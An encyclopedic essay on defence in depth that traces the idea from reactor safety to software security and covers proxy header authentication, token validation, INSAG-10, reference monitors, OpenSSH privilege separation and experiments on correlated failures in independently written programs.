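# Defence in depth as a design principle: building each security layer as if the one in front of it had failed

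## The rule and what it asks of a designer

Defence in depth is a design principle in computer security, and earlier in safety engineering, that puts several protections, called layers, between an attacker and the target. A layer might be a firewall (a filter on network traffic), a login check, a database permission, or a sandbox, which restricts the files, processes and networks that a program can reach. An attack meets the outer layers first, and the inner layers are closer to what they protect. The usual argument for the principle is that extra layers provide insurance. In *Defense in Depth*, McGraw and Viega recommend diverse defences so that a second layer can prevent a full breach if the first proves inadequate.

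In a stricter form of the principle, the designer of each layer assumes that the one in front of it has already failed, and builds the new layer to hold anyway. The trade association MESA uses nearly the same wording in a list of secure design principles, advising designers to assume that a compromise has already happened and to arrange the defences so that it is hard to widen. *Peeling back the layers on defence in depth*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, gives a matching criterion for the finished system, which is that undermining one component should not give an attacker the whole target. The attacker should need several separate compromises. One can then ask of any layered system which layer its designers assumed had failed, and whether the next one held when that layer did fail.

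A designer cannot answer either question by counting layers. ISACA's *Security in Depth*, from a professional association for IT auditors, describes an email that three products scan for malware in turn: the mail scanner, the firewall and the security software on the user's computer. That may be worth having, but the presence of three scanners is little evidence that the last would catch what the first two missed. Two layers also fail to provide depth if the inner one works only while the outer one does. McGraw and Viega give a stark example, writing that most companies put up one corporate firewall and then let the application server talk to the database unencrypted. The database may have its own login, but anyone who gets past the firewall can read the data as it crosses the network, without logging in.

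### Bypass and compromise

An outer layer can fail in two ways, which require different checks behind it. In a bypass, an attack reaches the inner layer by going round the outer one or passing through it in a form it does not recognise. The outer layer may still be working correctly. In a compromise, the attacker controls the outer layer and can use its credentials and its trusted status with other components. Hostile requests then arrive from the right address, in the right format and correctly signed.

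Many organisations, for example, put a server called a reverse proxy in front of a web application and let it handle logins. Telekom Security's *Smuggling HTTP headers through reverse proxies* (2020) describes a version from the company's own internal guidelines. The proxy checks the digital certificate that the user's browser presents. It copies a field such as the email address from the certificate into a header (a named line of text at the top of a web request) and forwards the request. The application reads the header and treats that person as logged in. As Telekom Security points out, an attacker then needs only a few headers to get in without a login.

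An attacker who bypasses the proxy and reaches the application's own network address can write the administrator's email into the header and become the administrator. *Reverse Proxy Authentication*, part of the documentation for the hosting product Dokku, warns that such a header is only as trustworthy as the network path in front of it. An attacker may also get a forged header through the proxy itself. Proxies normally delete any identity header the client sent before adding their own, but the security firm Praetorian describes attacks on this step. Some application software treats hyphens and underscores in header names as the same character, so a proxy that deletes only the hyphenated spelling can let the underscored one through. The connection between proxy and application is a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between components that deserve different degrees of trust.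 In this design, nothing on the application's side checks the requests it receives.

The application has to establish that the proxy recently authenticated this user for this application. Google Cloud's *Securing your app with signed headers* explains how to do this for the company's own login proxy, which attaches a token signed with a private key. The application verifies the signature against Google's published keys. It then checks that the token names the proxy as issuer and this application as audience, so that a token meant for a neighbouring application fails. It also checks that the issue time is in the past and the expiry time is in the future. A token is valid for at most ten minutes, plus a 30-second allowance for clock error at either end. The application must also reject a request with no token, which is easy to miss in code that checks the token only if there is one. The failures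 Google Cloud describes are mostly mundane: someone accidentally switches off the proxy, someone misconfigures a firewall, or a request comes from inside the same cloud project.

Leaving out one of these checks can undo the rest. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a load balancer (a server that spreads requests over several machines) that can also log users in and pass a signed token to the application. Any AWS customer can set one up, so a valid signature shows only that some customer's load balancer signed the token. In 2024 the security firm Miggo reported that an attacker could create a token this way and use it on an application that did not check whose load balancer had signed it. Of 371,000 deployments, Miggo counted more than 15,000 as potentially vulnerable. AWS told SecurityWeek that this did not bypass its service, since the attacker must already have a direct connection to a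 misconfigured application.

AWS has a point about where the defect lay, but under the rule, the application's designer should assume that someone can connect to the application directly. The mistake was also not confined to careless customers. AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2024-8901* concerns an adapter for these same tokens that validated neither the signer nor the issuer, and the remedy was to retire the package. In instructions quoted by Miggo, AWS now tells customers to verify the signer and to accept traffic only from the load balancer. Verifying the signer still works if the traffic restriction, which is another outer layer, fails.

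An attacker who controls the proxy can have it sign a valid token for any user, and that token will pass every check in the list. To defend against this, the application needs evidence about the user that did not come from the proxy.

Google's internal systems have the same problem on a larger scale, and Google Cloud (2024) explains the remedy using Gmail and the service that stores users' contacts. The contacts service can verify cryptographically that a request comes from Gmail, but with only that check, anyone who broke into Gmail could request any user's contacts at any time. So when a user's request reaches Gmail, Gmail sends the user's login credential to a separate identity service, which verifies it and returns a short-lived ticket naming that user. Gmail passes the ticket to the contacts service, which returns data only for the named user. According to course notes from MIT, the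 short lifetime limits the damage if someone steals the ticket.

The equivalent for a login proxy is to have a separate login service issue the token and the proxy only carry it. The makers of Rauthy, an open-source login program, advise validating tokens inside the application wherever possible and leaving logins to the proxy only as a last resort. The application can also have the login service get fresh confirmation from the user before any irreversible action. A hostile proxy that decrypts the traffic can still copy the tokens of logged-in users and use them until they expire. But the attacker can then impersonate only users who connected through the proxy, rather than any user at any time, and the login service becomes the next component to worry about.

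### Removing a layer on paper

A designer can apply the rule by crossing the outer layer off a diagram of the system, listing what an attacker could then do, and designing the inner layer to defend against the actions on that list. It is worth repeating the exercise with the outer layer still in place but under the attacker's control, because the list will be different.

For the company with the single firewall, the designer first assumes that the firewall has failed. The attacker can then read the database traffic, so the designer encrypts it. McGraw and Viega expect the attacker to turn next to one of the servers that hold the data unencrypted, and they suggest a second firewall around the application alone, so that the attacker can reach only the few services that the application deliberately exposes. The designer then assumes that the attacker has taken over the application server and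 can run any query that its database account allows. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, asks whether the web application has to read the password or credit card column or only write to it. If it only needs to write, a hostile request for the whole table fails even though it comes from the right server with the right password. The Center also advises using the internal firewall to protect the servers from the office network and the office network from the servers, since either is as likely to be compromised.

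In a 2020 book on secure and reliable systems, Google describes how its engineers applied this rule to App Engine, a service that runs customers' code on Google's machines. They first replaced the built-in functions through which a program could reach the network or the file system with restricted versions, and audited the language runtimes for memory errors. They then assumed that some of this would fail, because nobody was likely to find every exploitable flaw, so they rebuilt the Python runtime to run inside Native Client, a sandbox that blocks many kinds of memory attack. In case the sandbox failed too, they put a filter behind it on system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Any unexpected call shut down the runtime and raised an alarm.

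Over the next five years the team caught a few intruders exploiting flaws in one of the runtimes, and the sandboxes contained them. The inner layers held after an outer one had failed, though this is Google's account of its own system. The intruders were also security researchers, who may have had less reason than criminals to keep going.

The removal test sets no limit on the number of layers, and each new layer is more code to get wrong. *Defense in depth*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, makes this objection and illustrates it with passwords. Raising the minimum length from eight characters to fifteen may lead people to write their passwords down, which leaves the system weaker. Requiring a smart card as well as a password adds a layer that a stolen password does not defeat. The longer password does badly on the removal test because its length is irrelevant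 once an attacker has it.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that 10,000 attacks arrive and the outer layer misses 10% of them, so that 1,000 get past. An inner layer that misses 10% of those lets 100 through. An inner layer built to trust the outer one might miss 90%, and then 900 get through. In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given that":

P(both fail) = P(outer fails) × P(inner fails | outer fails)

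The chance that both layers fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% in the first design and 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% in the second. The rule is meant to reduce the last factor, the chance that the inner layer fails given that the outer one has. Improving the outer layer instead would be hard, as the last row shows.

| Outer layer misses | Attacks that get past it | Inner layer misses | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
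| 10% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| 1.11% | 111 | 90% | 100 |

To make up for the trusting inner layer, the outer one would have to become nine times better.

The percentages are invented, and real attacks don't come in a fixed batch of 10,000, because an attacker who finds a way through will use it again. The 10% in the first row also has to be the inner layer's miss rate on attacks that get past the outer layer. That rate may be far higher than its miss rate on attacks in general if one cause defeats both layers (a common-mode failure). This makes the inner layer hard to measure, because a tester who sends attacks from outside mostly learns about the outer layer, which stops nine in ten of them. Google Cloud offers a limited workaround, a special address that makes the login proxy attach a deliberately invalid token so that developers can see whether their application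 refuses it.

### Limiting the damage

The sum counts successful attacks as if each did the same harm. A component's blast radius is the most damage that can follow when an attacker compromises it, and a designer can shrink that radius without stopping any more attacks. The main tool is least privilege, which means giving each program and user only the permissions that the task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the classic statement of this principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and valued it chiefly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that it gives a rationale for where to put "firewalls", their term for internal partitions in general. They pair it with complete mediation, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorised. To do this, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of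 each request, which a name in an unsigned header does not provide.

Blast radius can be larger than it looks on the diagram. In large systems each running program, or job, logs in to other services under a role, and several jobs may share one. Google notes that an attacker who takes over one job can impersonate its role across the network and read whatever any job in that role can read, so the other jobs are in effect compromised too. The remedy is to give the jobs that handle photos and text chats separate roles, even if one team runs both. Access rules can also be too fine-grained. Rules for each operation that a service offers are manageable, in Google's judgement. Rules for the permitted values of every parameter multiply quickly, while a single rule for a whole server is easy to run but achieves much less.

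A layer can therefore prevent an attack, limit its damage or detect it. The signature check prevents attacks by refusing forged requests. The ticket for the contacts service limits the damage even if nobody has noticed that an attacker controls Gmail. Detection is worth little unless somebody acts on the alarm in time. The App Engine filter did two of these jobs, killing the program and alerting the engineers. An alarm that deep in the system was worth more than one at the edge because an attack had to get past other defences to set it off.

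Saltzer and Schroeder discuss detecting break-ins through a reliable record instead of preventing them. They compare this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get the papers but the owner will see the damage. They thought the idea rarely suited computers, because a clever intruder can undo the damage and erase the record. The removal test leads to the same worry, because an attacker who has the server also has any log it keeps. A log meant to reveal the break-in therefore has to be on another machine, where the server can add entries but not delete them.

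## From reactor barriers to security textbooks, 1950s to 2003

Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the phrase "defence in depth" to the French and German armies of the First World War, which built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points so that an enemy who took the front line could not break through. An army that fights this way can give up ground because the attackers lose men and time in every trench they take, and the defenders use that time to bring up reserves.

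Delay only helps if there are reserves to bring up, and this also applies to the fences and locked doors around a nuclear site. According to *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, these barriers all work by detecting or delaying intruders until a response force arrives, so they are not independent layers. Without that force, another fence would only delay an intruder by a few minutes.

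The engineers responsible for the first plutonium reactors, at Hanford in Washington state, borrowed the military language to describe their protections against a violent release of radiation. Wellock lists these "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a backup to the backup shutdown system. The engineers called this last one the "last ditch" device because it would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. Reactor designers can't give up ground as an army can, so they have to ask what happens if a given barrier fails, and what protection is left.

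In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, considered a case in which a series of failures had destroyed a reactor's core. It concluded that the public would still be safe unless two further lines of defence also failed (quoted in NRC 2016). The phrase "defence in depth" seems to have entered the nuclear industry a year later, in a description of plutonium extraction at Hanford. In 1965 the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

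The term's meaning remained loose. Wellock reports that some experts cared mostly about physical barriers, while others also gave weight to inherently safe designs, active shutdown and cooling systems, and how the reactor was operated. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) found that people had not always used or defined the term consistently. The motive was clearer. The NRC's *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* explains that the approach dates from a time when engineers were less able to analyse a whole plant as one system, and they used layers mainly to make up for not knowing how an accident would unfold.

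### Five levels and their independence

In 1996, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, set out the idea in full in the agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10). The group distinguishes barriers from levels. A water-cooled reactor typically has four physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world: the fuel material, the metal cladding around it, the walls of the cooling system, and the containment. The levels are the equipment and procedures that keep those barriers intact, or protect people if they fail. Each level comes into play when the one before it has failed.

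| Level | What has already gone wrong | Task of this level | Main means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | Prevent failures and abnormal operation | Conservative design, high-quality construction and operation |
| 2 | The plant is running abnormally | Detect the fault and return the plant to normal | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | An accident that the designers planned for has begun | Control the accident and protect the core | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
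| 4 | The accident has become severe | Limit its progress and its consequences | Accident management, complementary measures |
| 5 | A significant amount of radioactive material has escaped | Limit the harm to people outside | Off-site emergency response |

The fifth level applies the rule most strictly. The IAEA's advisers expected the other four levels to work, but they thought that dismissing evacuation plans for that reason would be inconsistent with defence in depth.

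Over time, designers assumed more kinds of failure. Early designers worked with three levels of defence and postulated accidents that began with a single event. In 1979 an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted much of a reactor core. After this and further research, engineers added measures for the complete loss of systems that already had backups, such as the electrical power supply, and plans for managing accidents that nobody had postulated.

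INSAG-10 makes the independence of the levels a key element of the design. A failure at one level, or even failures at several, should not spread to the levels behind. The report recommends putting duplicate safety systems in physically separate places, so that one fire cannot destroy them all, and building them differently, so that one design or maintenance mistake cannot disable them all. It singles out fires, floods and earthquakes because they can both cause an accident and disable the means of dealing with it.

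They also admit that independence is sometimes impossible. If the steel vessel that holds the reactor core suddenly bursts, there may be no independent level that can deal with it. In such cases they rely on making the first layer exceptionally good, with precautions that include careful choice of materials, regular inspection and extra margins of strength.

Independence also makes it easier to know how safe the plant is. With several independent levels, the IAEA points out, no single component has to be extraordinarily reliable, so engineers can observe how often each one fails. Suppose that three independent levels each fail once in 100 times:

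P(all three fail) = 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Engineers can check the failure rate of one level with a few thousand trials, while they would need millions to check a single barrier that should fail once in a million times. But multiplying the levels' failure rates is valid only if the levels fail independently, and the IAEA lists common causes of failure among the things that are hard to assess numerically. In its 2024 addendum on small modular reactors, the IAEA again notes that designers need to take full account of whether the levels are independent enough.

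INSAG-10 also has two rules against using one layer as a reason to neglect another. Having several defences does not justify running the plant with one of them missing, and accident management at the fourth level does not excuse poor design at the first three.

Not all of this carries over to computers. Unlike a failing pump, an attacker chooses when to act and looks for a single input that defeats two layers together. Most reactor accidents also develop slowly enough for staff to work out what is wrong and restore a failed system, while an intruder may not give defenders that much time.

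### Mutual suspicion and the reference monitor

In the 1960s and early 1970s, time-sharing systems let many users share one large computer, and their designers had to keep the users' programs apart. *Cooperation of Mutually Suspicious Subsystems in a Computer Utility* (Schroeder, 1972) addresses the harder case of two programs that must work together although neither owner trusts the other. A "computer utility" was a shared machine that would sell computing to the public much as a power company sells electricity.

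Schroeder's example is a consulting firm that has built an expensive model of city traffic and wants to sell access to it. A planning board wants to run the model on its proposals for new expressways. The firm does not want the board to copy its data or algorithm, and it needs to bill from a usage record that the board can't alter. The board wants to keep its unpublished routes and costs hidden from the firm.

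To satisfy both, Schroeder puts each program and its data in a separate domain. A domain is a set of capabilities, each of which names an object and the operations a program may perform on it. The processor checks every access against the program's current domain. When the board's program calls the firm's model, the processor switches to the firm's domain and gives the model temporary access to the input values, but not to the rest of the board's data. The board can start the model only through a few entry points the firm has chosen. When the model finishes, the processor switches back to the board's domain.

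The design protects each program from the other because either might be hostile, so neither is the outer layer. This makes it an early example of planning for a layer to be compromised as well as bypassed. The US standards agency NIST later used the idea of mutual suspicion in its own guidance. Schroeder claimed only that the walls around a program limit the damage if it malfunctions or turns out to be malicious. Ordinary users could run a borrowed program outside their own domain for the same reason.

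Schroeder also noted that the model could store the board's inputs and disclose them later, a hole he thought very difficult to close by purely technical means. He suggested that a practical solution would probably involve certifying programs and giving victims a legal remedy.

The scheme also depends on the processor and the supporting software that enforce the domains. If either is faulty, both parties lose their protection at once, and Schroeder left the correctness of the hardware and software outside the scope of his thesis. That was the problem James P. Anderson addressed in the same year, in a planning study on computer security for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a machine, even if some of them were hostile and could write their own programs. Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a single mechanism that checks every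 access by every program. He set three requirements for an implementation:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

This is an argument against relying on many layers. Testers in those years kept breaking into operating systems, and after each repair nobody knew how many flaws remained. Adding another imperfect check gives the attacker more work, but still nobody can say what the whole arrangement prevents. If one small mechanism meets all three requirements, a designer can say what it prevents, and a second check on the same accesses would be redundant.

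But verification can show only that a program matches its specification, not that the specification is right, that the hardware works, or that an administrator has granted the right permissions. If an attacker logs in with a stolen password, the reference monitor works as designed and lets the attacker in. It is also hard to keep the monitor as small as required in an operating system that has to do everything its customers want.

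The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because layers inside one computer usually depend on a shared mechanism to keep them apart. That mechanism resembles the reactor vessel in INSAG-10. Designers may have no independent level to put behind it, so it deserves the extra care that Anderson asked for. They can still add layers around it to handle permission mistakes and stolen passwords.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper contains support for both sides, but its eight design principles do not include defence in depth. Barnum and Gegick's *Design Principles* (2005) is a collection for a website funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. It credits the two men with founding the subject and quotes them on how a system should fail, but it quotes only later writers under "Defense in Depth".

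Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of economy of mechanism is close to Anderson's position. They wanted designs small enough for people to inspect line by line, since ordinary use does not reveal a gap in protection. Their closest principle to layering is separation of privilege, which holds that a lock needing two keys is safer than one needing a single key. If different people or programs hold the keys, a single accident or betrayal cannot open the lock. Their principle of least common mechanism, minimising what users share, serves the same purpose as independence in a reactor.

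Another of the eight, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. A programming mistake in such a system tends to shut out a legitimate user, who complains. In a system that permits everything except what a rule forbids, a mistake tends to let somebody in, and this may go unnoticed. The difference is especially important for an inner layer, because it may get little hostile traffic to reveal its mistakes while the outer layer works.

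### Hard outside, soft inside

Companies that connected to the internet in the 1990s mostly relied on a firewall. Bill Cheswick of AT&T Bell Laboratories had already described the drawback in a 1990 paper on AT&T's internet gateway. He compared the company's network to a sweet with a crunchy shell and a soft, chewy centre. The gateway protected the machines inside so well that nobody had tested them against attack.

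Cheswick nevertheless built the shell itself by the strict rule, using two machines joined by a private link. The outer machine faced the internet, and Cheswick treated it as untrusted. The inner machine offered the outer one only a few carefully guarded services, so the internal network would have some protection even if an attacker took complete control of the outer machine. But an attacker who got past both would find little resistance on the internal network.

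Companies could once reasonably trust everyone on their internal networks. David LeBlanc, a security specialist at Microsoft, recalls in *Programming Secure Systems in an Insecure World* (2002) that anyone on the corporate network used to be someone the company had let in through the front door and could throw out for misbehaving. The internet, meanwhile, was like a small town of academics and enthusiasts. Once companies connected their networks to it, trusting everyone inside was no longer reasonable.

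A firewall also has to be the only way into the network. Bob Blakley, a security architect at IBM, called the belief that there is no other entrance the first of *The Three Myths of Firewalls*. Employees who wanted to work from home set up their own connections with modems or remote-control software, and attackers could use those too. Other attacks passed through the firewall. In their textbook *Building Secure Software*, which Barnum and Gegick excerpt, Viega and McGraw write that attackers seldom bother with the firewall itself unless it has a known flaw, and instead go for the applications visible through it. Meanwhile, programmers had begun to send other kinds of traffic through port 80, which firewalls leave open for the web. The firewall can be working as built in all these cases, so they count as bypasses.

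The US military made defence in depth official policy in 2000. That February, its Joint Staff published a brochure comparing a computer network to a castle. Over two centuries, castle builders went from a mound with a wooden fence to rings of stone walls, moats and gatehouses, and added places from which the defenders could fight back. The Joint Staff wanted computer defenders to use successive barriers and an organised response to any attack in the same way. It wrote that the defence depends on people, operations and technology together.

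The brochure warns that using the same method on successive barriers may not work against a variety of attacks, so the strengths of one safeguard should offset the weaknesses of another. Yet the Joint Staff also expected the network boundary to protect internal systems that had no defences of their own. Those systems fail the removal test because nothing protects them once the boundary fails.

In June the Department of Defense (2000) ordered its components to carry out a defence-in-depth strategy. They had to guard the perimeters of their networks and provide "appropriate degrees of protection" for the computers and applications inside. They also had to keep weaknesses in one connected system from undermining the protection of another, and all systems were subject to test break-ins.

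A paper from the National Security Agency (NSA), written at about the same time, is more useful to a designer. It names the same three elements of people, technology and operations. The NSA assumes that even the best products have weaknesses and that an adversary will eventually find one, so it pairs two lines of defence against each class of attack. Against a hostile insider, the first line is physical security and checks on staff, and the second is access control with a record of what each user did. Against tampering with software before delivery, the first line is a trustworthy process for developing and distributing it, and the second is a check by the computer of the program's integrity while it runs.

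The NSA asks that each mechanism present the adversary with a unique obstacle and combine protection with detection. An attacker then risks discovery even at layers that fail to stop the attack. The paper's example is nested firewalls at the outer and inner boundaries of a network, each with an intrusion detection system. The inner firewall can apply finer rules because it guards fewer machines. However, two firewalls that share a flaw would not meet the NSA's condition that each obstacle be unique, and an attack carried in permitted web traffic may pass through both.

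The NSA advises matching the strength of each defence to the value of what it protects and the threat at that point. It adds that stronger mechanisms often make more sense at the network boundary than on users' desktops. This is sensible budgeting if the boundary usually holds, but it leaves weaker defences to stop an attacker who gets through.

### What the textbooks told programmers

The military papers were about networks, but around the same time two textbooks presented the principle to software developers. Viega and McGraw's textbook contains the example of the unencrypted database traffic, but they state the general principle more mildly, saying that if one layer proves inadequate, another will "hopefully" prevent a full breach.

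They illustrate this with a bank, where robbers who get past the cameras and the guards still face bulletproof glass, locked doors and a vault. The idea that several imperfect defences can be stronger than any one of them seems to contradict their first principle, which is to secure the weakest link because a system is only as secure as its weakest part. They answer that the weakest-link principle applies to parts whose security functions do not overlap. Two separate doors into the same room are only as secure as the weaker door. If one door stands behind the other, a robber has to get through both, which adds security as long as the same key does not open both.

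Other guidance from the period put more emphasis on the number of layers. In 2001 NIST, which Barnum and Gegick also quote, recommended combining a filtering router, an application gateway and intrusion detection to increase the work an attacker must do. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, advised using several complementary products so that the failure of one would not remove all security.

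Michael Howard and David LeBlanc were blunter in *Writing Secure Code*, which Microsoft made compulsory reading for its whole Windows division. In the second edition, from December 2002, they ask the developer to imagine the application as "the last component standing", with every defence around it destroyed, and then to "build the system as though the firewall has been compromised". People often remember the last word as "breached".

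The misremembered word makes a small difference, because a breached firewall could simply have been bypassed, while a compromised one might be under the attacker's control. Howard and LeBlanc do not seem to have intended this distinction. They use "breached" themselves a sentence later, and they illustrate the point with a castle whose outer wall has fallen and whose army captain proposes to surrender because the enemy is inside. They differ from Viega and McGraw mainly in how likely they expect failure to be. Viega and McGraw prepare for the possibility that a layer is inadequate, whereas Howard and LeBlanc tell the developer that the layer in front will probably be compromised and ask what the plan is. An appendix to their book lists "ridiculous excuses" they had heard from programmers, including, according to the O'Reilly table of contents, "We're secure—we use a firewall."

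They also show how an inner check can fail without anybody noticing. A program calls a function to check whether a user may do something, and refuses only if the function returns the code for "access denied". If the computer has run out of memory, the function returns a different error code and the program allows the action. An attacker who can exhaust the memory can therefore bypass the check. The remedy is to go ahead only when the function reports success, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

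In the 2002 interview with Microsoft, Howard applies the same thinking to privileges. Many Windows programs of the time ran only for administrators. An attacker who exploited a flaw in one could do anything an administrator could, such as install software that attacked other machines. The same flaw in a program running as an ordinary user would give the attacker only that user's powers. In *Writing Secure Code*, a review of the book, Cohen (2003) praised the two men for trying to change Microsoft but wrote that he would not have approved the book for publication. He saw it as an account of how the company had botched security and was trying to recover.

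In August 2003 the Blaster worm tested one of Microsoft's inner layers of defence. It spread through a flaw in a Windows service that accepts requests from other computers. The worm sent more data than the service had set aside room for, and the excess overwrote nearby memory so that the service would run the worm's code. Microsoft had compiled the Windows Server 2003 version of this service with an option that checks for such overwriting while the program runs. Howard reports in *Top Ten Strategies to Secure Your Code* that the check detected the attack and killed the service before the worm's code could run. The flaw was still there, and an attacker could still use it to crash the service, but on those machines the attack no longer led to a remote takeover.

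### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

By then OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to other computers over an encrypted connection, applied the idea more thoroughly. A login server on a Unix system needs full administrator rights, known as root, to check any user's password, read the machine's secret key and start a session as whichever user logs in. It also has to interpret complicated messages before it knows who sent them. In the older design one process did all of this, so a programming error in the message handling could give a stranger complete control of the machine.

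Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman split the server in two, and described the work in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003). They assumed that an attacker would take over the part that talks to strangers. A login then proceeds as follows:

1. When somebody connects, the server starts a process with root rights, called the monitor. The monitor starts a child process, which gives up its rights, switches to an account that can do almost nothing, and confines itself to an empty directory.
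2. The child handles the conversation with the stranger and sets up the encryption. At one point it needs a signature made with the machine's secret key. The child never holds that key, so it sends the data to the monitor, which returns the signature.
3. The stranger sends a password or some other proof of identity. The child passes it on, and the monitor checks it and keeps its own record of the result. A hostile child gains nothing by announcing that the login has succeeded.
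4. Throughout, the monitor accepts only the few kinds of request that make sense at that stage. If the child asks for a terminal before anyone has logged in, the monitor ends the connection.
5. After a successful login, the child hands over the state of the encrypted connection and exits. The monitor starts a new child with the rights of the user who logged in, and this child carries on the session.

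The fifth step needs a new process because Unix does not let an unprivileged process turn itself into another user.

The design draws on both ideas from 1972. The monitor is designed not to trust its own child process, just as Schroeder's programs were designed not to trust each other, and it is kept small so that people can check it, as Anderson wanted. About two-thirds of the server's code now ran without root rights. An attacker who exploited an error in that code before logging in would control a process with no access to files and no useful account. An attacker who did so after logging in would gain no rights beyond those of the account. Browser makers later used a similar split to contain hostile web pages.

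In June 2002, shortly after they began shipping privilege separation, the developers learned of an error in the login code that could give a remote attacker root access. They urged administrators to install version 3.3, which still contained the error but ran the faulty code in the unprivileged child. An attacker who found the error could still take over the child, but would have needed a second flaw to get further, either in the monitor or in the operating system kernel that both processes ran on. Version 3.4 fixed the error within days, and the details became public only then.

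## Tests of whether layers fail independently, 1986 to 2026

Three levels of reactor defence that each fail once in 100 times will fail together once in a million times only if their failures are independent. In the 1980s some software engineers made the same assumption about programs. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong on the same input, so a few mediocre programs can form a very reliable system. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. The Airbus A310 already had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and researchers had proposed similar arrangements for shutting down nuclear reactors.

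John Knight and Nancy Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes on a hard problem even when they work alone. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a test of this idea. Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a program to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They all worked from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. To be accepted, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not weed out the mistakes the programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference version.

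Six of the programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127. The difference was 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed 2.33 to reject independence at the 99% level.

In one especially striking pair, a program from Virginia failed on 323 of the million inputs and one from California failed on 936, including all 323. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input. If the Virginia program had been an outer security layer and the California program an inner one, the inner layer would have missed less than 0.1% of all inputs but would still have missed everything that got past the outer layer.

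The mistakes behind the joint failures were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

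Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless, and they limited the finding to the program they had tested. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found the same result forty years later with AI coding agents as the programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they gave the agents the original specification and got 48 programs that passed the entrance test. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues trace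 most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, while Knight and Leveson thought that none of their students' shared faults came from it. Under either explanation, having the programmers work separately could not remove the cause.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee explained coincident failures with a mathematical model in which the teams have no contact at all. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Write θ(x) for the chance that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two teams working separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

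P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

This variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So on average, programs written by completely separate teams will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods, where an input may be hard for one method and easy for the other. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative.

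Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the model to attacks. They consider two intrusion detection systems, A and B, watching the same network. Each has its own chance of missing a given attack, θ_A or θ_B, and an average miss rate over all the attacks that arrive, Q_A or Q_B. For the next attack:

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is high when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose 90% of attacks are ordinary and 10% are hard, and each layer misses 1% of the ordinary attacks and 91% of the hard ones.

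| Kind of attack | Share of all attacks | Each layer misses | Both miss, within this kind | Both miss, as a share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Hard | 10% | 91% | 82.81% | 8.281% |
| All | 100% | 10% | | 8.29% |

Each layer misses 10% of attacks on average, so if they failed independently, 1% would get through both. The true figure is about 8.3%, and the difference of 7.3 percentage points is the covariance. The outer layer changes the mix of attacks that reaches the inner one. Hard attacks are only 10% of what arrives at the outer layer but 91% of what gets past it, and the inner layer misses 83% of what it receives. That is nearly as bad as in the earlier example of 10,000 attacks, where the inner layer missed 90% because its designer had relied on the outer one. In this case neither layer was designed to rely on the other, but both have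 the same weakness.

Some security specialists object to using probabilities here because attackers act deliberately, not at random. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender still doesn't know who will attack next or how, and that probability is the right way to describe this uncertainty. They accept that nobody can know θ for every possible attack, so they suggest estimating miss rates for each type of attack and adding up the results, as in the table. This works if the layers fail independently within each type, which is more plausible when the types are narrow.

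### Layers with different weaknesses

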